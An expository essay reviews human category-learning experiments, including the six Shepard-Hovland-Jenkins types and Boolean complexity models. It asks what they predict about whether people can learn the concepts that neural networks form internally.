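# What Human Category Learning Predicts About Which Machine-Learned Concepts People Can Learn

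## Category-learning experiments and machine-learned concepts

Human category learning is the process by which people learn to sort objects into groups, including objects they haven't seen before. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since at least 1920, mostly with invented categories. People learn some of these categories in a few minutes, but many participants fail to learn others. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also learn to sort their inputs, often into categories that no person chose. If people could learn those categories too, a trained network would be a source of knowledge about its subject as well as a tool. The psychological experiments are relevant to that possibility because they measured what makes a category hard for people to learn.

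In this literature, a *category* is a set of things that belong together, and a *concept* is the idea in someone's head that picks them out. This distinction follows *Categorization and Concepts*, a handbook chapter by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho. Experimenters usually care less about the objects than about the *category structure*, the pattern that determines which combinations of feature values belong to a category. At least 30 studies have used the same nine-object structure, with materials ranging from yearbook photographs to line drawings of rocket ships. Invented materials keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, but Goldstone and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that findings about such categories apply to the concepts of ordinary life. Concepts formed inside a network are even further removed from the categories in these experiments than everyday concepts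 are.

### One experiment, trial by trial

In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated, with more people, a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. The 1961 study had compared six ways of dividing eight objects into two groups of four. In the 1994 study, 120 undergraduates each learned two of the six divisions. The objects were squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines inside.

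Suppose squares belong to Category 1 and triangles to Category 2, but a student isn't told this. A large dotted triangle appears on the screen. The student guesses Category 1, and the computer reports an error. Next comes a small solid triangle. Thinking that size might matter, the student tries Category 1 again and is wrong again. The two triangles differ in size and line style but belong to the same category, so the student now suspects that shape matters, and correctly answers Category 1 when a large dotted square appears. The form of the feedback varies between laboratories. In *Deficits in Category Learning in Older Adults*, which used the same kind of task, the object reappeared on the screen under a green "Correct!" or a red "Incorrect!", with the right answer printed below.

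The trials continued this way in blocks of 16, with each object appearing twice per block. A student finished after four consecutive error-free runs of eight trials, or after 400 trials. For each student and problem, the experimenters randomly chose which physical property played which role, so that no division was easy merely because people notice shape sooner than line style.

This procedure yields the proportion of errors in each block, which shows how learning progresses, and *trials to criterion*, the number of trials a person needs to complete the error-free run. For the division by a single property, errors fell to 2.5% in the second block and 0.3% in the third, and students needed 44.0 trials on average. The error-free run takes up 32 of those trials, so the last mistake typically came within about the first dozen.

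These figures are more useful for comparing categories than as absolute quantities. In *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013) gave the six problems to people recruited online. On almost every problem, these participants took nearly twice as many blocks as the undergraduates had, and many never mastered the problem they were given.

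A person could reach the criterion by memorising eight answers. Even so, Crump and colleagues note that some divisions stay harder than others, which many researchers take as a sign that people look for a regularity. Accuracy on new items is a more direct check. In a classic experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made patterns of nine dots by shifting the dots of unseen originals slightly at random. People learned to sort these patterns, then sorted others that had not appeared in training. New items can also reveal which cue a learner relied on. Participants in *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery* learned to tell "blickets" from "snargs", which differed both in the colours of their squares and in the relative lengths of three lines. Some test items then had three equal lines, so only colour could help, and others had all four colours in equal shares, so only line length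 could.

### Dimensions

A *dimension* is a property on which the objects vary, such as size, and it is *binary* if it has two values. Dimensions are *separable* when a person can attend to one and ignore the rest, as with size and shape. They are *integral* when people perceive them as a whole, as with the hue and brightness of a colour patch.

Whether dimensions are integral or separable affects which categories are hard to learn. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave the six problems to 288 people, using objects that varied on integral dimensions. In earlier work with separable dimensions, people had found a problem that depends on two dimensions easier than three others that depend on all three, but here the order reversed. Selective attention may explain this, since people who cannot attend to one dimension by itself gain little from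 another being irrelevant. The structure of a network's concept therefore does not by itself determine how hard the concept is for people to learn. The difficulty also depends heavily on whether people can separately perceive the properties it combines, and nobody knows that beforehand.

### What a learner stores

Psychologists disagree about what people remember after such training. On the *rule* account, learners test hypotheses until one works, then remember a definition such as "white and square". Everything that meets the definition is an equally good member of the category. This account fits everyday concepts badly. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no definition of "game" includes both roulette and Frisbee but excludes wars and debates.

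On the *prototype* account, learners summarize a category as its average or most typical member and judge a new object by its resemblance to that summary. If so, some objects should be borderline cases, and some members should be better examples of the category than others.

In the *exemplar* account, the learner stores individual cases, or exemplars, rather than a summary, and groups a new object with the stored cases it most resembles.

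Each account suggests a different way to teach someone a concept: state the rule, show a typical member, or give many examples. Experiments cannot easily decide between the accounts because, as Goldstone and colleagues warn, a result supports one kind of memory only under some assumption about how people use that memory.

### Concepts inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations, and a training procedure adjusts its settings until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how such models learn "but not what they learn". At each stage of the chain, the network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for concepts in these activations.

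A *machine-learned concept* is any unit, direction or cluster that responds to some inputs and not to others. A *unit*, the simplest of these, is a single number in a network's list of activations. Researchers found units in early text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, though nobody had trained the networks to track them. A *direction* is a weighted combination of many units, and a *cluster* is a group of inputs whose activations lie close together.

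Responses come in degrees, whereas the experiments described above need members and non-members. A threshold supplies them. Let z₁, …, zₘ be the activations that an input x produces, and let w₁, …, wₘ be the weights that define a direction. The input's score is

s(x) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ,

and the inputs with s(x) > t form a category. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. For a cluster, closeness to its centre can serve as the score. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, give the general form: take any quantity that one can read off the network's internal state, choose a range of its values, and the two together pick out a set of states.

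An experimenter can now show people inputs from either side of the threshold, one at a time, and ask them to guess the category of each. But a single direction yields many categories, depending on how many marginal cases the threshold admits, and some may be easier to learn than others. Dividing inputs this way also discards how strongly the network responded to them. And because the network has transformed its inputs many times, a straight cut through the activations may correspond to a complicated grouping of the pictures or sentences themselves.

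Naming machine-learned concepts creates a different problem. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, object that a familiar label encourages people to assume the unit's concept is the same as theirs, when the two probably overlap but differ in systematic ways. They would prefer to give the machine's concept a new word.

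### Studying a model for what it has learned

"Microscope AI" means training a model on a body of data, inspecting what it has learned and letting people act on the findings, rather than using the model for its outputs, as most users do. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger's example is Google Translate, which people could examine for the linguistic knowledge behind its translations instead of using it to translate text. The appeal was safety, since a model that people only examine takes no actions in the world. But Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI that acts.

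Scientific models are a natural place to test whether people can learn machine-learned concepts. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, from AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech, presents protein models as instruments for finding functional sites and structural motifs. *Glyph* (2026) mines a clinical model for concepts associated with future disease, and counts a concept as interpretable if an automated procedure can use a description of it to tell cases apart with at least 75% accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6% passed, but a high rate was to be expected because the reports already described clinical findings in words. The test also measures how well an automated procedure can use a description, and a doctor might do better or worse.

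A microscope is useful only if someone can understand what it shows. Hubinger allows that the insights might instead feed into decisions automatically, but then people are again trusting a result they cannot follow. Olah's own forecast suggests that understanding will become difficult. He expected the concepts in networks to become clearer as models improved, up to about human level, and then to give way to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

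### The dispute over alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept "alien" if it matters to the network's computation and people could never understand it, no matter how it was explained. Concepts that people lack today but could learn with effort or a good explanation are not alien, and many machine concepts may be of this kind. The strong version of their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class. The weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The conjecture assumes that the human learner has enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools.

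The strong version of the claim is modeled on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can likewise explain any other mind of its class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no proof, and they leave the boundaries of the class to later work. Until someone draws those boundaries, the strong version is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an apparent counterexample falls outside the class.

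Pierucci and colleagues argue instead that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. One of their arguments is that there are only countably many finite descriptions, but an idealised network with infinitely many internal states has uncountably many sets of states, so some sets have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2ᴺ sets of them (even eight objects allow 256), many of which would need descriptions too long for anyone to use. Nearly all such sets are arbitrary, however, and the argument doesn't show that trained networks use any of the indescribable ones, which Pierucci and colleagues leave to experiment.

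Their point about search methods is stronger. Most tools for finding concepts start from a human label, and even with those that don't, researchers tend to count a finding as a success when a human label fits it. The familiar look of the concepts found so far is therefore poor evidence about how many unfamiliar ones exist.

Hewitt and colleagues take an intermediate position. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. But they think people can learn new concepts just beyond what they already know, and they cite four chess grandmasters who learned some new concepts from AlphaZero.

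Category-learning experiments can inform this dispute but not decide it, because they usually test people without aids. Crump and colleagues, for example, asked participants not to use pen and paper, and excluded seven who said they had. Someone with a written rule and a table to consult might still learn a category that nobody learns under such conditions, so a failure in these experiments would not refute the optimists' conjecture.

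### Three senses of absorbing a concept

"Understand" covers several abilities here. A person may *recognise new cases*, sorting unfamiliar items correctly on whatever basis. They may *apply a rule deliberately*, checking an object against a criterion step by step. Or they may *state the concept in words* well enough for somebody else to sort by the description.

People can recognise games without being able to define the word "game". Even when they know a rule for a category, they may not rely on it alone. Goldstone and colleagues report that people who know a simple, clear-cut rule still classify frequently seen items better than rare ones, and that doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles an earlier case, even in respects they know to be irrelevant.

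An experiment can measure how well people sort objects separately from how confident they are and whether they can state the rule. In *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, Žauhar, Bajšanski and Domijan (2016) had students sort objects, rate their confidence after each answer and then see whether they were right. The students wrote down the rule after they finished sorting. On the two harder of the three problems, confidence rose more slowly than accuracy, and students were still not fully confident in the block where their accuracy peaked. People seem to learn to sort objects before they become sure of how they do it.

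This gives two quantities to measure for a machine-learned concept. *Learnability* is how well people sort new items after seeing examples, and *describability* is how well they sort them after reading a description. Which one matters depends on the use. A radiologist looking for a sign on a scan may need only to recognise it, whereas a scientist who wants to test or dispute a network's discovery must be able to describe it.

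## The six category types of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six ways of dividing eight objects into two equal categories. The objects vary on three binary dimensions, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects as Category A, with the other four forming Category B. Many of these differ only in which property plays which role. For example, "squares against triangles" has the same structure as "large against small". Counting divisions with the same structure as one reduces the 70 to six, known as the *SHJ types*.

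| Type | An example of Category A | Groupings of this type | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | large black square, small black square, large white square, small white square | 6 | 1 |
| II | large black square, small black square, large white triangle, small white triangle | 6 | 2 |
| III | large black square, small black square, large white square, small black triangle | 24 | 3 |
| IV | large black square, small black square, large white square, large black triangle | 8 | 3 |
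| V | large black square, small black square, large white square, small white triangle | 24 | 3 |
| VI | large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | 2 | 3 |

In Type I, shape alone determines the category. Type II depends on both shape and colour, with black squares and white triangles of either size in Category A. Logicians call this pattern an *exclusive-or*, or XOR. Neither property alone helps predict the category, since half the squares and half the black objects are in Category A.

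In the table, Types III, IV and V all contain every square except the small white one, and they differ only in which triangle takes its place. Sorting by shape alone therefore gets six of the eight objects right in each type. Type III also follows the rule "small and black, or large and square". In Type IV, every member has at least two of the features large, black and square, which makes it a small family-resemblance category. Type V is easiest to describe as a rule with an exception. In Type VI, the members are the objects with an odd number of the features large, black and square. Knowing one or two of an object's features therefore doesn't help predict whether it is a member.

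The number of possible groupings of each type follows from its structure. Type I can use any of three dimensions and put either value in Category A, which makes six groupings. Type II can use any of three pairs of dimensions, again in two ways, which makes another six. Type IV has a central member that differs from each of the others in one feature, and any of the eight objects can be the centre. The members of Type III form a chain in which each step changes a different dimension, such as large white square, large black square, small black square, small black triangle. A chain can start at any of eight objects and change the dimensions in any of six orders, but this counts each chain twice, once from each end, so there are 8 × 6 / 2 = 24. In Type V, one member differs from two others in one feature each and from the fourth in all three. There are eight choices for that member and three for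 the pair closest to it, which makes 24. Type VI has two groupings, because its members all have either an odd or an even number of the features small, black and triangular. The total is 6 + 6 + 24 + 8 + 24 + 2 = 70.

### The order of difficulty

The 1961 study had only six participants. On their first encounter with each type, they made the fewest errors on Type I, more on Type II, more still on Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on Type VI.

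Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the comparison in 1994, with 40 learners for each type, and found the same order. Averaged over all 25 blocks, the error rates were 1.0% for Type I, 3.2% for Type II, 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5% for Types III, IV and V, and 14.3% for Type VI. These averages are low because they count learners who had reached the criterion as making no further errors. In the fifth block, which gives a better idea of the differences during learning, learners made no errors on Type I, and the error rates were 3.1% for Type II, between 8% and 15% for Types III to V, and 21.7% for Type VI. The differences among Types III, IV and V were not statistically significant. Each student learned two types and did better on the second, but the order was the same both times.

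Students reached the criterion in all but six of the 240 attempts, and four of those six were on Type VI. The order therefore reflects how quickly people learn these categories rather than whether they can learn them. Eight objects can be memorised, but a network's concept usually covers far too many inputs for that, so a structure that only slowed the students down might prevent someone from learning the concept.

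### Similarity and attention

Type II is the surprising case. According to a simple theory of learning, what a person learns about one object carries over to other objects in proportion to their similarity. Type II should then be hard to learn, because its members include exact opposites, such as the large black square and the small white triangle.

A short calculation makes the prediction precise. Let two objects that differ on d dimensions have similarity sᵈ, where s is a number between 0 and 1. An object's similarity to itself is then 1, and its total similarity to all eight objects is (1 + s)³. The theory predicts that a category is easier if more of this total comes from an object's own category. For the large black square in Type II, the contributions from its own category are 1 for itself, s for the small black square, s² for the large white triangle and s³ for the small white triangle.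 Its share is

(1 + s + s² + s³) / (1 + s)³,

and the other members have the same share. For Type IV, the average share is

(1 + 1.5s + 1.5s²) / (1 + s)³,

which is larger for every s between 0 and 1. If s is ¼, the average shares are 80% for Type I, 75% for Type IV, 74% for Type III, 69% for Type V, 68% for Type II and 61% for Type VI. Other values of s change the percentages but not the order, so similarity alone always puts Type II fifth, when people in 1961 and 1994 put it second.

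Shepard and his co-authors suggested that people learn to attend to the dimensions that matter. In Type II a learner can ignore size, and the large and small black squares then count as the same object. Suppose that learners have a fixed amount of attention and divide the part that had gone to size equally between shape and colour. Each of those dimensions now gets half as much attention again, so a mismatch on one of them reduces similarity to (¼)^1.5, or ⅛, instead of ¼. The share for Type II rises from 68% to

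(1 + 1/64) / (1 + 1/8)² ≈ 80%,

which is above the 75% for Type IV. Types III to V gain little from shifting attention because they need all three dimensions. The same repair works in full-scale models: Nosofsky and Palmeri report that models based on remembered exemplars reproduce the human order if they include selective attention, and make Type II too hard if they don't. Another explanation is that people look for rules and find short ones first, which would also favour Type II.

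The calculation also fits the reversal that Nosofsky and Palmeri found with integral dimensions. For coloured rectangles that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, the order from easiest to hardest was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, as the calculation predicts from similarity without attention. The difference between Types V and II could be chance, but people made significantly more errors on Type II than on Types III and IV. Type II was also harder than Type IV whichever dimension was irrelevant, so one awkward dimension can't explain the result. However, people learned every type more slowly than in the earlier studies, and Nosofsky and Palmeri say another difference between the experiments may have contributed.

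*REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how people acquire separable dimensions, reviews evidence that many pairs of dimensions lie somewhere between separable and integral. It also describes an experiment with shape, size and colour, every pair of which is separable. Type II was reliably easier than Type IV only when size and colour were the relevant properties and shape was the irrelevant one. The 1994 study assigned properties to roles at random, so its averages could hide such differences.

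### Instructions and names

The 1994 students also had a hint that there was a rule to find, because the experimenters told them that the relevant rule and dimensions for the second problem had nothing to do with those for the first. In 2013 Kurtz and colleagues ran experiments on how much such details matter. *Phonological concept learning* (Moreton, Pater and Pertsova, 2015) reports that when the instructions did not mention a rule, accuracy on Type II fell to the level of Type IV or below, and that several other laboratories found the same. People also did worse on Type II relative to Type IV when the features were harder to name, with a speckled or checkerboard filling in place of black or white.

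But hints cannot be the whole explanation. In the online experiments by Crump and colleagues, people at first learned Type II only slightly faster than Types III to V, and changing the pay made little difference. The experimenters then made everyone pass a quiz before starting. One question was whether the rule would change from block to block, so anyone who passed knew that there was a rule. Results for Types I and IV then came close to the laboratory results, but the error curves for Types II and IV remained similar. However, 73% of people eventually mastered Type II, compared with 56% for Type IV.

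Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, taught people categories of alien rocket ships in two experiments, the second with features that were easier to name. In the first, the ships varied in wing width, stripe length and booster size, and people learned every type except Type I poorly. In the second, the ships had a blue or green stripe, a pointed or rounded nose cone, and wide or narrow wings, and the categories had shorter names. People did significantly better on Types I, II and VI than in the first experiment, and the improvement on Type V fell just short of significance. Even with the easier features, though, they did not learn Type II significantly better than Type V.

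Morgan and Johansen were mainly interested in a different way of learning, *feature inference*, which half of their participants used. The screen showed the name of a ship's category and two of the ship's features, and the participant had to supply the third. The experiments covered only Types I, II, V and VI, because in Types III and IV the missing feature is sometimes ambiguous. Type I was again the easiest, but accuracy on the other three types differed much less than usual. In the first experiment, the differences among those three were too small to distinguish from chance.

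People who learned by sorting also showed no advantage of Type II over Type V, so inference was not responsible for its absence. Inference did change which cue people tried first. With the category name on the screen, they tended to start with a rule based on the name, which made Type I quicker to learn because the name alone determines the missing feature. In Type V the name gives the right answer for only six of the eight ships, but in the first experiment about half of the people who learned by inference kept relying on it for long stretches.

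After the second experiment, participants described how they had done the task. Of those who mastered Type VI, 21% gave some version of its odd-even rule, which is to remember one ship and its category, then put a new ship in the same category if it differs from the first in two features and in the other category if it differs in one or three. Type VI is the hardest type to learn from examples, but this rule is fairly short, so a category that is hard to learn from examples may still be easy to describe. A person who reads the rule might sort correctly from the first trial, but Morgan and Johansen gave nobody the rule in advance.

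### Sounds, monkeys and children

The classic order is also hard to find in spoken material. Moreton and colleagues turned all six types into rules about which words an invented language allows, and made pictures with the same structures for comparison. They trained people without telling them whether their answers were right. With both words and pictures, some patterns that depended on fewer features were harder to learn than patterns that depended on more.

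A lack of feedback might explain that result, so *The comparative study of inductive bias* (Moreton, 2015) compared training with and without feedback. The words varied in length (two or three syllables), in stress (on the first or second syllable) and in whether their consonants were stops, like b and t, or fricatives, like f and z. A Type II language might have stops in its short words and fricatives in its long ones. After training, participants heard pairs of new words and chose the one that belonged to the language. They performed near chance on Type II, even those who said they had been looking for a rule. They did slightly better on Type IV, perhaps because a rule about one property is enough for 75% accuracy. Participants who named at least one relevant property of a Type IV language scored 76% on average.

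Of the 69 people whose answers Moreton tabulated for Type II, 58 named none of the three properties, although all three are easy to name and separate, at least for someone who knows what to listen for. The only person who described the pattern approximately correctly got 91% of the test words right. Type II may have been so hard here because selective attention can't help with a property that the learner hasn't noticed.

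Monkeys, unlike people, find Type II (XOR) categories very difficult, even when the objects are visual. Smith, Minda and Washburn (2004) found this in *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, when they gave monkeys the six types. Like people, the monkeys learned Type I most easily and had the most difficulty with categories that require memorising each object. The study tested only four monkeys, but they completed more than 300,000 trials between them, according to the University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004). Smith interpreted the results as showing that monkeys depend on how much the members of a category look alike, while people depend on whether they can find a short rule.

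Later work weakens the contrast. In *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman found that both species kept making errors on XOR categories. In a study that Sanborn and colleagues review, children of three, five and eight all learned Type II less well than adults did, although even the three-year-olds matched adults on Type IV. People thus seem to acquire their ease with Type II, and to show it only with some materials and tasks.

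### Describing a network's concept in human dimensions

After reviewing the variations, Morgan and Johansen conclude that Type I is fairly reliably the easiest and Type VI the hardest. Type II can rank anywhere from second to fifth easiest. For machine-learned concepts, this supports the prediction that people will easily learn a concept that depends on one visible property and struggle with one that depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. It doesn't support a general prediction that concepts with two relevant properties are easier than those with three.

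The type of a concept depends on the properties we use to describe it. If we define a property called "match", which black squares and white triangles have and all other objects lack, the Type II category in the table becomes a Type I category, because match alone decides membership. A network could contain a unit that responds to match, and counting the relevant units would then make the concept look as simple as possible. But a person who sees only shapes and colours would still have to learn an XOR. The number of units or directions a network uses for a concept is therefore weak evidence of how hard the concept will be for people.

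A researcher would first have to express the concept in properties that people perceive, and then find out whether people can attend to those properties one at a time. To check this, the researcher could build a Type II and a Type IV category from the properties and teach both to people who know that there is a rule. If people learn Type II faster, they are probably attending to the properties separately, and the classic order is a reasonable guide to difficulty. If they learn Type IV faster, similarity is the better guide, and network concepts whose members look alike should be easier to learn than concepts with a short logical rule. None of the experiments described here used properties taken from a network, so both predictions are untested.

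A poor result on such a check may improve with practice. Sanborn and colleagues cite evidence that colour experts separate the dimensions of colour better than other people do, and that practice in sorting by hue and saturation makes the two more separable. People who fail to learn a network's concept might therefore do better if they first practised sorting by each of the concept's properties alone.

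## Boolean complexity: difficulty as the length of the shortest rule

If people look for rules and find short ones first, the length of a category's shortest rule should predict how hard the category is to learn. Neisser and Weene proposed this in 1962, but it attracted little interest until 2000, when Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* tested it on a much wider range of categories than anyone had before.

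The *Boolean complexity* of a category is the number of feature mentions, or *literals*, in the shortest logical formula that picks out exactly its members. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not". A feature counts every time it appears, and "not black" counts as one literal, as "black" does.

### Reducing a formula

Let a stand for "triangle", b for "white" and c for "small", so that not-a means "square", not-b "black" and not-c "large". The Type II category of black squares and white triangles then has this formula, which simply lists its four members:

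(not-a and not-b and not-c) or (not-a and not-b and c) or (a and b and not-c) or (a and b and c)

The list contains 12 literals. Its first two entries, the large and the small black square, differ only in c. Size therefore makes no difference to black squares, and the two entries combine into (not-a and not-b). The last two entries combine into (a and b) in the same way, which leaves

(not-a and not-b) or (a and b)

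with four literals. No shorter formula will do. In a formula made of "and", "or" and "not", a feature that appears only once always counts in the same direction, either for membership or against it. But being white counts for a triangle and against a square, so colour has to appear twice, and so does shape.

Type I shrinks from 12 literals to one in this way, but Type VI shrinks only to 10 because each feature's effect depends on both of the others. Feldman hypothesizes that people learn a category well to the extent that they can compress the list of its members.

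### The amoeba experiment

Feldman calculates complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which matches the order in which people usually find them difficult. Six categories are too few to establish a general law, so he tested every structure with three or four binary features and two, three or four members, counting members in the smaller of the two sets. There are 41 such structures, in six families. Three features give 3, 3 and 6 structures with two, three and four members respectively, and four features give 4, 6 and 19.

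The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. All 8 or 16 possible amoebas appeared on the screen together, with the examples of a new "species" in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. Participants had five seconds of viewing time per object in the smaller of the two sets, so 10 seconds for a set of two and 20 for a set of four. The amoebas then appeared one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to show whether each belonged to the species. Each person worked on only one of the six families, which had 20, 22, 27, 44, 45 and 57 participants.

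Accuracy generally fell as Boolean complexity rose. Within individual families, complexity explained 37% to 98% of the variation in accuracy (R²). The high figures need some caution because two of the families contain only three structures each, and a straight line often fits three points well. Across all the families, complexity explained about half of the variation together with a second factor, the choice of which set to call the species. Complexity predicted accuracy least well for structures with four features, and Feldman attributed the remaining variation to unknown strategies.

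Feldman tested people on the same amoebas they had just studied, so the test measured how much of a fully displayed category they could remember after a short look. They never had to extend a rule to unfamiliar objects. Someone learning a network's concept would usually see a small sample of inputs and have to generalise from it, and Feldman's results are only indirect evidence about that kind of learning.

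### Labelling the smaller set

The second factor is *parity*. A category and its complement, the set of all objects outside it, have the same Boolean complexity, because putting "not" in front of a formula adds no literals. Yet people did better when Feldman presented the smaller set as the species and the larger as the non-examples than the other way around. In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a 2013 review, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird estimate that parity explained almost 20% of the variation in his data, which leaves roughly 30% for complexity.

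Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s showed that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", although each rule has two literals. Psychologists took this as evidence that logical length matters little, but parity gives a new explanation. The only objects that "black or square" excludes are white and triangular, so both rules separate one combination of features from the other three. That one combination is the member of the "and" rule and the non-member of the "or" rule. Feldman concluded that people learn a rule more easily when its members are the smaller set, and that no one had fairly tested whether length matters.

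The reason the smaller set helps is less clear. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that positive examples of a rarer category may be more informative to someone learning from a sequence of cases. This can't fully explain the effect in Feldman's participants, who saw every object at once.

For a network's concept, the experimenter can choose which side of the threshold to call the category. Parity predicts that people will learn the same division better if the category is the side with fewer inputs, but this is untested.

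### A shorter formula for Type III

Feldman's match with the six types depended on a mistake in the formulas. In binary notation, with a 1 wherever a, b or c is true, the members of Type III are 000 (the large black square), 001, 010 and 101. Feldman's formula groups the three squares together and adds the triangle:

(not-a and not (b and c)) or (a and not-b and c)

This has six literals, and further factoring doesn't shorten it. But the members can also be paired differently. 000 and 010 are the large squares, and 001 and 101 are the small black objects, which gives

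(not-a and not-c) or (not-b and c)

with four literals. Type III therefore has the same Boolean complexity as Type II.

The rule for Type IV is also shorter than Feldman thought. Objects belong to the category if they have at least two of the features large, black and square, which can be written with five literals: "(large or (square and black)) and (square or black)". The corrected complexities of Types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10.

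Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas using the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure for simplifying logical expressions, and reported that the new complexity values no longer predict the order of difficulty. The new values predict that Type III is as difficult as Type II and that Types III, IV and V have a definite order of difficulty. The results of the 1994 replication fit neither prediction.

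The correction weakens the general trend much less. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that nine of Feldman's values for the 41 structures are wrong. Feldman's original values account for 45% of the variation in accuracy across those structures, and Vigo's improved values account for 42%. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, Feldman's own participants had not reproduced the classic order exactly.

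Feldman used shortcuts such as factoring because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general. Anyone who scores a network concept with many features will face the same problem, and the shortest formula they find will often give only an upper bound on the concept's complexity.

### Which operators may a rule use?

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird raise a deeper objection. They see no good reason to allow "and", "or" and "not" in formulas but leave out "or else" (exclusive-or), which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. With exclusive-or, Type II becomes "square or else white", which has two literals, and Type V becomes "square, or else both white and small", which has three. Type VI also takes only three, "large or else black or else square", because a chain of exclusive-ors is true whenever an odd number of its parts are true.

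Allowing exclusive-or does not shorten the rules for Types III and IV, which stay at four and five literals respectively. The predicted order from easiest to hardest becomes I, II, V and VI tied, III, IV. Type VI should therefore be fairly easy, but people find it the hardest of all. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the predictions for Feldman's other categories are also much less successful when exclusive-or is allowed.

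Other choices of operator also change the lengths. A language with an operator for "at least two of" would need only three literals for Type IV. A language whose only operator is "not both" can still express every category, but it needs four literals for "black or square" instead of two.

Feldman compared Boolean complexity to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs. But for rules of ten literals or fewer, the change from switching operators can easily be larger than the differences between categories. Rule length can therefore predict what people will find hard only if we know which operators they use, and people may not use the operators that make a concept short for a network.

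### Weighing length against errors

A learner may also be content with a short rule that is sometimes wrong. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), built a model that includes this possibility. It assigns every rule a probability with Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × e^(−bQ)

Here Q is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong, and b determines how heavily each error counts. P(rule), the probability of the rule before any examples, comes from a grammar that builds rules by a series of random choices. Long rules need more choices, so they are less probable. To classify an object, the model adds the probabilities of all the rules that include it.

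One of their examples has nine labelled objects with four features. A rule with one literal gets two of the objects wrong, and a rule with four literals gets them all right. The short rule's prior probability is tens of thousands of times higher. If b is 1, its two errors reduce this advantage by a factor of only e², about 7, so the short rule remains more probable. If b is 6, the factor is e¹², about 160,000, and the long rule becomes more probable. Seeing the same examples repeatedly has the same effect as raising b, so with practice the model moves from simple approximate rules to complicated exact ones.

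With b set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for Types I to VI. This is the classic order, and Type III is harder than Type II even though both have four-literal rules. The prior gives slightly higher probability to rules that reuse features, as the Type II rule does. The model also seems to be at an early stage of learning, because its error rates on the harder types are close to the 25% produced by sorting Types III to V by one feature and the 50% produced by guessing on Type VI.

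If b is 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V. People show a similar reversal with integral dimensions, but Goodman and colleagues leave open whether their model explains it or matches it by accident.

### Inferring the operators from people's answers

Goodman and colleagues had to assume a set of operators, but Piantadosi and colleagues tried to infer it by building versions of the model with different operators and checking which best predicted people's answers.

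The researchers recruited 1,596 people online and taught them 108 concepts, each under the name "wudsy", supposedly a word from an alien language. On each round, a participant saw between one and five shapes of various colours and sizes, decided which of them were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Earlier rounds stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Each concept had two fixed sequences of 25 rounds, and about 20 people completed each one. The researchers fitted each version of the model to one sequence and tested it on the other.

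For concepts that "and", "or" and "not" can express, the version that also had "if" and "if and only if" predicted best, explaining 88% of the variation in individual answers. The version with only "and", "or" and "not" explained 87%, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the two. Versions whose only operator was "not both" or "neither" did significantly worse. A model that compared new sets of shapes with remembered ones explained 55%.

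The same results look different when used to predict each concept's average difficulty. The version with "and", "or" and "not" accounted for 70% of the variation in average accuracy, the richer version for 60%, and a version without a preference for short rules for 6%. Predicting difficulty therefore seems to require some preference for simplicity, but the extra operators bring no clear benefit.

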